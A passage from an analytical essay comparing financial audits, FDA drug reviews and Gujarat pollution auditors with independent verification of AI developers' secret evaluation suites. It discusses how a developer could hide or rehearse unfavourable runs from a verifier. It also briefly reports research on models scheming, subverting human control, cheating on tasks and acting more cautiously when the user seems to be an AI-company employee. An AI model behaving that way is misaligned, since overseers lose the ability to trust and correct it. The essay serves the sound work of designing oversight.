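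The fraud lasted as long as the evidence came through people the company had chosen, and collapsed within days of the banks' answers. EY said that the fraud was elaborate and involved several parties, and that even thorough audit procedures might not uncover such collusion. This defence has some merit, because both banks suspected that junior employees had helped with the false papers, and a letter to the wrong person at either bank might have brought back a false answer. But that does not explain why an auditor would accept a screenshot as evidence of so much money.

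The US fraud standard, PCAOB's *AS 2401*, supports much of EY's general point. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so, and a third party colluding with the company may send a false confirmation. Tests that work well for finding mistakes may miss fraud, because the people responsible are hiding it. The standard suggests making tests harder to anticipate, for example by counting cash without notice or visiting warehouses on unexpected dates. Auditors may also check for boxes stacked in a hollow square, which makes the stock look larger than it is.

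### How often auditors fall short

PCAOB inspectors review parts of selected audits each year and publish the share with serious deficiencies. In 2025 they examined 780 audits and found serious deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% in 2024, as Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The rates vary widely between types of firm.

| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
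| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Within the Big Four, the 2025 rates were 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). Audits of brokerage firms, which the table leaves out, did much worse. Inspectors faulted 66% of those they selected (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

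A deficiency in these figures means that the auditor signed its opinion without gathering enough suitable evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's books or managers.

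The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That figure is a minimum, because inspectors who cannot examine the companies' books will miss some misstatements.

The rates also do not describe audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose the ones they think are risky. Of the 64 EY audits they reviewed in 2025, they picked 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four. All three deficient audits came from the 48. Over three years, inspectors found deficiencies in 39 of 139 EY audits chosen for risk (28%) and in 4 of 48 chosen in other ways (8%). All 12 of the audits picked at random in 2025 were clean, but by the formula above, that rules out only a deficiency rate of about 22% or more.

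The latest improvement may partly reflect gentler inspection. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, calculates that the recent trend would have brought the rate to between 14% and 17% in 2025. It fell to 8%, and he puts the odds that chance explains the fall at one in 14,000.

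Kramer notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can also contest draft findings in private before publication. He acknowledges any link between these facts and the low rate is speculation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and people, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

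Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* gives the sceptics some support. It reports that a global survey by audit regulators found a slight rise in 2025 in the share of inspected audits with problems. Some of the US improvement is probably real, since the rate of problems had begun to fall under the previous board. But outsiders cannot tell how much, because the law keeps the draft findings confidential.

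### Drawing a sample from a secret suite

Sampling would help an AI developer keep its tasks private. If a verifier draws 55 tasks and their transcripts from a suite of 400, it never sees the other 345. But exposure grows with each new sample. If the same verifier draws a new random sample of 55 from that suite for each of four models, it will have seen about 179 of the 400 tasks.

The verifier has to draw the sample, and only after the developer has handed over digital fingerprints of all 400 records. A developer that knew the selection beforehand could alter those 55 to look better. The developer will also sometimes say that a selected task is too sensitive to show. When paperwork is missing, auditors treat the item as an error and check whether their conclusion still holds. If it doesn't, they look for other evidence. Without a rule like this, the developer could remove its worst records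 from the sample by calling them secret.

A new verifier would also have little reason to trust the developer's internal checks. An auditor can test whether two managers approved each payment, but few outsiders have tested whether an AI company reliably reviews its graders or records all its runs. Control risk should therefore start at 100%, so the top row of the earlier table applies.

Even a well-drawn sample is useful only if the verifier can recognise errors in it. Auditors treat the risk of missing an error in a sampled item as separate from the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample. In a suite like CoBench, the verifier may need an experienced engineer to decide whether the model's diagnosis was wrong or just worded differently. A reader who always defers to the AI grader would find no grading errors even after checking all 400 tasks.

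Materiality is harder to set than in accounting because a task has no dollar value. The headline score counts a one-hour bug fix and a three-week research problem equally. If 20 of the 400 tasks are long research problems, a random sample of 55 will contain two or three of them on average, and has about a 5% chance of containing none. An auditor would examine all the largest items and sample the rest. The verifier could likewise check all 20 long tasks and sample the others, or make each task's chance of selection proportional to the hours an expert would need. But the long tasks probably also reveal the most about the developer's research.

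Errors in AI tests are likely to cluster, because one faulty script or rubric can spoil a whole family of tasks. Suppose the suite has 20 families of 20 tasks, and a missing file makes every task in one family unsolvable. A random sample of 55 tasks would miss that family about 5% of the time. A verifier might prefer to read all 60 tasks in three randomly chosen families, to avoid setting up many different environments, but this would miss the broken family 85% of the time. Reading one task from each family would always include a broken one and would expose only 20 tasks. It would be a poor way to find scattered errors, though, so the verifier would also want a larger random sample.

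Clustering helps once the verifier finds an error. A verifier who finds a broken grading script can ask the developer to regrade every task that used it, whereas an auditor who finds one mistyped invoice learns little about the others.

### A substitute for the bank

No sample of the 400 records will reveal a run that the developer left out. Double-entry bookkeeping helps accountants somewhat with this problem because it records each transaction in at least two places. When a company sells goods on credit, it records both the sale and the customer's debt. If somebody deletes the sale, the goods missing from the warehouse and the customer's later payment no longer match any recorded sale. The customer's own books also show the purchase. Deleting an evaluation run creates no such mismatch in the score, and no customer has a separate record of the run.

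The verifier can still use the auditor's method of working backwards from later events, because people who run an evaluation usually tell somebody the result. A verifier could take the slides from the meeting that approved the release and a sample of staff messages from the weeks before it, then trace every score they mention to a declared run. If a slide shows 53% and the only declared run scored 31%, the developer has to explain the difference. This works only if the verifier chooses the messages, and it would not catch a team that had agreed to keep quiet about undeclared runs.

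If the developer rents its computing power, the nearest equivalent to the bank is the cloud provider. The verifier could ask the provider directly which accounts the developer holds and how many chip-hours each account used each day. The provider would not need to see any tasks.

However, a cloud provider knows much less about an evaluation than a bank knows about a deposit, and a few extra runs would not stand out in its usage totals. Eight runs of the fictional suite take 4,000 chip-hours, which would be less than 0.2% of the chip-hours available in one day to a developer with 100,000 chips.

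The developer could agree to run its official evaluations in a separate account used for nothing else. The provider could then confirm the account's total usage, and 4,000 chip-hours would stand out if the developer had declared only one run. But the developer could still rehearse in its main account, much as a dishonest company might keep an undisclosed bank account. To find those rehearsals, the verifier would again have to rely on the developer's own job records.

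The provider may also have a stake in the answer. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether the party they ask is free from bias towards the company. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Microsoft has done the same for OpenAI. Google trains its own models on its own chips in its own data centres, so a verifier checking Google would have no outside provider to write to.

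## Choosing and paying the verifier

A cloud provider that has invested in a developer may be reluctant to report awkward facts about it. This is a greater concern with the verifier, who judges the evidence and often hopes to be hired again. Drug regulation, financial audit and an experiment with pollution auditors in India show three ways to choose and pay a verifier.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | What a harsh verdict can cost the verifier |
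|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency (the FDA) | The law names one agency | Taxpayers and industry fees | Political trouble, but no lost customer |
| Private auditor (company accounts) | The company's board | The company | The client |
| Assigned verifier (the Indian experiment) | A third party, by lottery | A central fund | Very little |

### A regulator that charges fees

Congress has let the FDA charge drug companies for its reviews since 1992. In the 2025 financial year, the fee for a full application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, and fees of all kinds cover nearly half of the agency's budget. But the company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't take its application to a rival American agency, so the FDA doesn't lose a customer when it rejects a drug.

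The industry has more influence over the terms of the fees. Every five years the FDA negotiates them with drug companies and in return promises to meet deadlines, such as deciding most standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, deadlines could have the same effect at an agency funded entirely by taxes.

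### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Listed companies choose and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron from the mid-1980s. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron was using partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for earlier years by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

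Some people at Andersen had seen the danger. In February 2001 a group of partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. A record of the meeting includes a remark that the fees might reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, a specialist who advised Andersen's audit teams on difficult accounting, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off its Enron work.

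Consulting became the main suspect because it had brought in more than half of the fees. The wider evidence against it is mixed. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, found no significant link between companies correcting their accounts and what they had paid their auditors for designing financial software or for internal audit. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor corrected their accounts less often, while those that paid for unspecified other services did so more often. An audit fee of $25 million a year would by itself give an auditor reason not to upset a client.

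### The Sarbanes-Oxley remedies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying for their own audits but changed much of their relationship with their auditors. An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial software, value its assets or run its internal audit. It may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.

Under the Act, a company's audit committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so that the executives who prepare the accounts do not choose who checks them. The committee consists of directors who may take no fees from the company other than for their board work. The partner in charge of an audit and the partner who reviews the work must each hand over to a colleague after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. If a member of the audit team leaves to become the client's chief executive or chief financial officer,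 the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year.

The Act also created the PCAOB, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for most of this work, and no company can reduce its share by choosing a more lenient inspector.

Inspection seems to make auditors tougher. Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, even those of companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

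### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where a 1996 court order made many polluting plants hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution control board, which could close plants that broke the limits. The plants wanted low readings, and they chose and paid their own auditors.

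Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board for two years to test another system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned 233 of them to the new system at random. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had several parts:

- the research team assigned each plant an auditor at random;
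- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit;
- engineers went back to some of the plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of readings for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke) exceeded the legal limit, while back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the reported values were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. The new system cut that share to roughly 6%.

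Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

This case resembles a secret AI evaluation more than Enron does, because the plant owner, like the fictional developer with the 31% figure, benefits from a number below a threshold.

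### Which part did the work?

Because Duflo and her colleagues tested all the changes together against the old system, their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The lottery and the central fund removed auditors' incentive to please plant owners. But those two changes alone would have given auditors little reason to take readings at the chimney, because an auditor on a fixed fee can save a day's work by inventing them. The back-checks made inventing readings risky. Without the lottery, the back-checks might have achieved less, since honest auditors could still have lost clients. The fee may also have mattered, because plants had often paid less than proper measurements would cost.

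Accuracy pay began in the second year, so comparing the two years gives a rough indication of its effect. The comparison is only rough because accuracy pay began for all the auditors in the new system at once, after they had already had a year to learn that the back-checks were real.

The back-checks were probably essential, then, and nobody tested the lottery or the central fund on its own. The fall in emissions also depended on owners believing that the board might act on a bad report. By contrast, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, reported that roughly doubling the number of inspections by the board's own staff in Gujarat barely changed average emissions. In 2015 the state adopted random assignment of auditors for all plants in the audit scheme.

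### OpenAI's four assessors

AI developers have so far mostly chosen their own verifiers. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), they will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone would notice it.

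METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample saved versions of the model, read records of its training and testing, and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has the task closest to checking a secret suite. It will review OpenAI's private tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with their unedited reasoning and many transcripts of earlier runs. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish a record of its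 requests and OpenAI's refusals.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well be useful, but it would hardly count as an audit in the accounting sense.

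All four projects concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. None is meant to recompute a score for AI research ability, so a claim like the fictional 31% would remain unchecked.

Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though the company covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. This avoids Andersen's most obvious problem, dependence on client fees, but an evaluator can depend on access in the same way. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, and the two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, on terms they have not settled. Evaluators who want to take part in that assessment have a reason to soften their criticism during the pilot. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted report. This lets Transluce bypass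 the managers whose work it is judging, somewhat as an auditor can by going to an audit committee.

The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would probably discourage an employee who wanted to report an undeclared run. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

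Apollo has also criticised the terms. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo complained in public within three weeks, so it does not look captured, but it may still finish without an answer.

### What each evaluator may publish

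METR's employee-like access at Anthropic began a month earlier, in October. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes six researchers with company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. The company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the scheme to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. But bank inspectors work for the government, and a bank can't end the arrangement.

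The publication terms differ a good deal between agreements, even when the same evaluator is working for the same developer.

| Agreement | What the developer may withhold | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; remarks by employees that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How the gaps limit its conclusions |
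| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; every result on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic withheld material, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |

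The last row describes the strongest arrangement, because the developer gives up most of its discretion before it knows what the evaluator will find. This applies prespecification to secrecy. The broader terms of METR's November assessment let it state its main conclusions about risk freely and publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's position was weaker earlier in the year, when the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

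Transluce's ban on publishing results for internal-only models would be the most damaging term in a check of AI research ability, because those models matter most there.

OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before they are published, which is one of the seven principles it proposed in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible if an evaluator has found a security hole, but if the evaluator has found that a reported score is wrong, the developer could release the model before the error is made public.

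### Close enough to see, too close to criticise

Embedding auditors in a company can make them too close to its staff, a problem that rotating audit partners was meant to reduce. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, on auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the Friday drinks and find that the staff have become almost their friends. Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that a million files can leave them as helpless as none. Both points seem right, so the access auditors need can also weaken their independence. Rotating individual auditors while keeping the same audit organisation would ease this conflict, but it would remove people just as they learn where things are kept.

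Krywko reports research by Transluce which found that models adapt to who the user appears to be, and tend to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies, though the average effect was small. An evaluator who logs in from a company laptop may look like an employee to the model, and would do well to repeat some tests from an ordinary customer account.

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has a fair record of independence. It says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed its early-warning threshold. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, meets the conditions less clearly. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell AI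 services to large companies, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would not necessarily forbid a similar arrangement between an auditor and its client, but people question such arrangements because Enron paid its auditor $27 million for consulting.

OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These matter more in AI than in accounting, because evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of researchers.

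### An auditor by 31 December

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire an external auditor. The six companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed to dates in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each is to hire its auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

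The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. It also lets a company hire whichever auditor it likes, as Enron did. Unfortunately, the deadline for choosing an auditor comes before the deadline for convening an independent committee. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, that committee picks the auditor, but a company that doesn't have one yet could meet both deadlines by letting its managers pick the auditor in December and convening the committee in January. OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of its commitments under the accord, so a company may be able to keep the pledge by using an evaluator who looks at only one part of its work.

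Three states have gone further than a pledge, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of the bills.

Illinois has the firmest rule, SB 315, which requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. California passed two complementary laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a state commission to study how to license auditors and to recommend legislation, which the state may consider in 2027.

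A register keeps out unqualified verifiers, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient verifier on it. Gujarat's auditors also needed the state's approval, and they still reported 7% when the true figure was 59%. California could assign verifiers from its register by lottery and have developers pay into a common fund. It would then have most of the Gujarat system, but would still need someone to do the back-checks.

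### Inspecting the inspectors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also call for standard contracts that would make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies. Several of the contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if audits became normal, but it counts in their favour that they also propose oversight of auditors.

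Copying the PCAOB exactly would be a mistake, because its inspectors see the auditor's files but not the company's books. In Gujarat, engineers checked pollution auditors' reports by going back to the chimney and measuring emissions again. An inspector of AI auditors should likewise be able to open the run logs and give the model tasks, without relying on the first verifier's notes.

Rechecking a verifier's work need not take long. Suppose a verifier has read 55 of the fictional developer's 400 tasks and passed them all, although the grading was wrong on ten of them. If an inspector rereads 11 of the 55, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the errors is about 92%. A verifier who expected this would be less likely to pass tasks without checking them properly.

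The serious objection to all these schemes is that too few people are available to run them. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. METR, which needed 11 weeks for its November assessment of Anthropic, is now working inside OpenAI as well. Six large companies are looking for auditors in the same month. A lottery among four or five organisations would assign each developer the same verifier again every few years, and the developer could get to know all of them.

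Strict independence rules would shrink the pool of possible verifiers further. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to test the company's methods for preventing scheming. An accountant might treat that work as disqualifying, but it is part of the reason Apollo knows what to look for. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting, so that one organisation need not employ every kind of expert. The lead verifier could then have no ties to the developer and only a modest knowledge of its technology, but would hire specialists for particular tasks and sign the conclusion. The specialists would still need to disclose their ties, and the back-checks should concentrate on the tasks judged by those with the closest ties to the developer.

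## Reporting a conclusion while keeping the evidence secret

After a confidential check, the public usually sees only the lead verifier's signed conclusion. Readers who cannot see the files need to know exactly what the verifier is vouching for, so financial auditors use a few standard wordings. The FDA publishes much more of its reasoning, but for most of its history it did so only for drugs it had approved.

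### Four opinions on a set of accounts

An auditor's report on a listed company gives one of four verdicts. The last column of the table applies each verdict to the fictional developer's score.

| Opinion | What the auditor tells readers | Equivalent for the score of 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The score is accurate in all material respects |
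| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a named error, or a named part that the auditor could not check | The score is accurate except for 40 tasks that the developer would not show |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | The score misrepresents what the model did |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence and gives no opinion | The developer refused to hand over the run log |

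An auditor who gives an unqualified opinion vouches that the accounts follow the accounting rules and that the auditor has gathered enough evidence to be reasonably sure of this. The auditor does not vouch for the company's management or share price. If the auditor seriously doubts that the company can survive another year, the report must include a warning.

Investors in US companies rarely see a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer of opinion, because the Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept accounts that carry one. The company has to correct the accounts or produce the missing evidence. Auditors can therefore force changes by threatening to qualify their opinion, and investors never hear about the dispute. AI developers face no such rule, so one could still release a model after receiving a qualified opinion on its score.

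A verifier of a secret suite would often have to decide what to write when the developer withholds something. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite the accounting standards as precedent. Those standards are milder, though. An auditor who can't get the evidence qualifies or disclaims the opinion but doesn't assume the evidence was bad. The milder rule is probably better for AI, since a developer may have a real security reason to refuse, and readers who know what it withheld can draw their own inferences.

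### What the public thinks an audit means

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an audit provides and what the public believes it provides. Auditors must look for fraud large enough to distort the accounts, but they promise only reasonable assurance of finding it. Many people nevertheless take a clean opinion to mean that there was no fraud.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reviewed 1,921 cases of fraud by employees and managers in its 2024 survey. Outside auditors first detected 3% of them, while tips exposed 43%. This suggests that an audit is a poor way to find out whether anyone in a company is stealing. The 3% figure doesn't measure how well audits work, though, because most of the cases were thefts too small to matter to a large company's accounts.

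Some of the gap exists because auditors fail to do what they promised, as the PCAOB's inspection results show. Explaining "reasonable assurance" more clearly would not have helped Wirecard's investors, because the company's auditor had accepted screenshots as evidence of cash.

The gap could easily be wider for AI. If a developer prints "independently verified" beside its 31%, many readers will conclude that someone has shown the model cannot do AI research, when the verifier may have confirmed only that 124 divided by 400 is 31%.

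### What the FDA publishes about approved drugs

When the FDA approves a drug, it states that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients described on the label, and that there is substantial evidence the drug works for a particular use. Approval does not mean the drug is harmless or better than its competitors.

The agency also posts its staff's medical and statistical reviews, after removing trade secrets and personal details. According to *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project*, researchers who compare drugs for US health programmes search these reviews for unpublished trials and altered outcomes, though some reviews appear late and the site has few from before 1997. Turner and colleagues also used FDA reviews to find the missing antidepressant trials. Investors cannot challenge an audit opinion this way, because the auditor's working papers stay private.

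The FDA has recently removed some material from these packages. Citeline's *US FDA’s Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions* reports that the agency's drug centre no longer routinely posts the minutes of its mid- and late-cycle meetings with sponsors, or some of the correspondence. The centre says it wants to publish the most scientifically useful material sooner.

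### When only the company speaks

If the FDA decides it cannot approve an application in its current form, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter listing the faults. For decades the agency treated these letters as confidential and let the sponsor decide how much to tell the public.

FDA researchers had the letters, so they could compare them with the sponsors' press releases. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) covers all 61 applications that had first received such a letter from the FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers split each letter into separate statements about what was wrong and looked for each one in the sponsor's press release. The releases matched 93 of 687 statements, or 14%, as RAPS reports. The rate was hardly better for the most important subjects, with matches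 for 30 of 191 statements about whether the drug worked and 22 of 150 about safety.

Sponsors issued no press release for 11 of the 61 complete response letters (18%), and for another 13 (21%) they issued a release that matched nothing in the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015). The public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons in these 24 cases.

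The 14% figure probably makes sponsors look worse than they were, because it gives a minor objection the same weight as a fatal one. Sponsors were more forthcoming when the FDA wanted a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness, which is expensive and which investors need to know about. Of 32 press releases in such cases, 19 mentioned the request. But seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned the deaths (Pharmacy Times, 2025). No sponsor published the letter itself, according to *The many problems of the research enterprise* (Doshi, 2015).

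Sponsors disclosed even less when the FDA turned an application away before reviewing it. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that applicants had disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. Most of the reasons were scientific, so companies were withholding more than paperwork problems such as missing forms.

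### The FDA starts publishing its letters, and stops, and starts

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into a public database. All were for products it later approved, and most were already public, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. In September the FDA went further, releasing 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that sponsors had withdrawn, and promising to release future letters promptly after sending them. Many of these letters were heavily redacted or described rejections that the public already knew about, as BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* notes.

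The law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA in April 2026 on behalf of an unnamed drug company, calling the releases unlawful. The FDA paused them, confirmed the pause in July, and within days posted 14 more letters, BioSpace reported. *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), dated 2 October, restated the agency's commitment to openness about rejections and cited Lurie's findings. Six weeks later, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases seemed to have stopped again. A sponsor that receives a rejection letter in December 2026 cannot reliably predict whether the public will see it.

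While the policy was in force, it gave companies a reason to be more careful. Debevoise, in *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), advised them to assume that the letters would become public and to avoid describing selectively what the FDA had told them. This is evidence of what lawyers recommend to companies worried about liability. Someone would have to repeat Lurie's comparison to find out whether press releases also became more accurate.

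Redaction is also a practical burden. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, favoured publishing the letters but decided against it. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, he later said the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them, not industry objections.

### Whose secrets are they?

The drug industry's first argument against publishing rejection letters is that sponsors gave the FDA sensitive information under assurances of confidentiality and regulations that barred the agency from releasing the letters before approval, as lawyers argue on the legal news site Mondaq. Eva Temkin, a former FDA lawyer now in private practice, says publication breaks the agency's own regulations and the law on how agencies may change their policies. RAPS also reports her concern that it may hinder discussion between sponsors and the agency. A letter can reveal a manufacturing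 problem, or even that a company has applied to sell a drug, and competitors can learn from an expensive failure without paying for it. More modestly, the petition also asks for advance notice so that sponsors can contest the redactions.

Morten and Kapczynski (2021), in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, argue that secrecy about drugs can kill people. Their main example is the painkiller Vioxx, which earned Merck about $2 billion a year until the company withdrew it because it caused heart attacks and strokes. Independent researchers later found signs of the danger in data that the FDA had held nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. An FDA official estimated that tens of thousands of people had died. Outsiders did not have the data at the time. Even with it, they might not have raised the alarm in time, because the later researchers had the advantage of knowing what to look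 for.

Morten and Kapczynski want the FDA to publish safety and effectiveness data for every newly approved drug, with minimal redactions, and older data for a few highly important drugs. Sponsors would prepare the redacted versions themselves, which would answer much of Gottlieb's objection. Researchers could get the most sensitive data by signing a data use agreement, a contract that limits what they may do with it. Morten and Kapczynski maintain that existing law allows all this, but industry lawyers disagree. The two scholars also concede that data are of little use without people who have the money and skill to analyse them.

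Much of the dispute is about what counts as a trade secret. The industry's case for secrecy is strongest for manufacturing details, which would help a competitor copy the drug. It is weakest for the results of trials on drugs already on sale. Publishing a finding that more of the treated patients died would hurt the sponsor mostly by putting people off the drug, which is a weak reason to withhold the finding from them.

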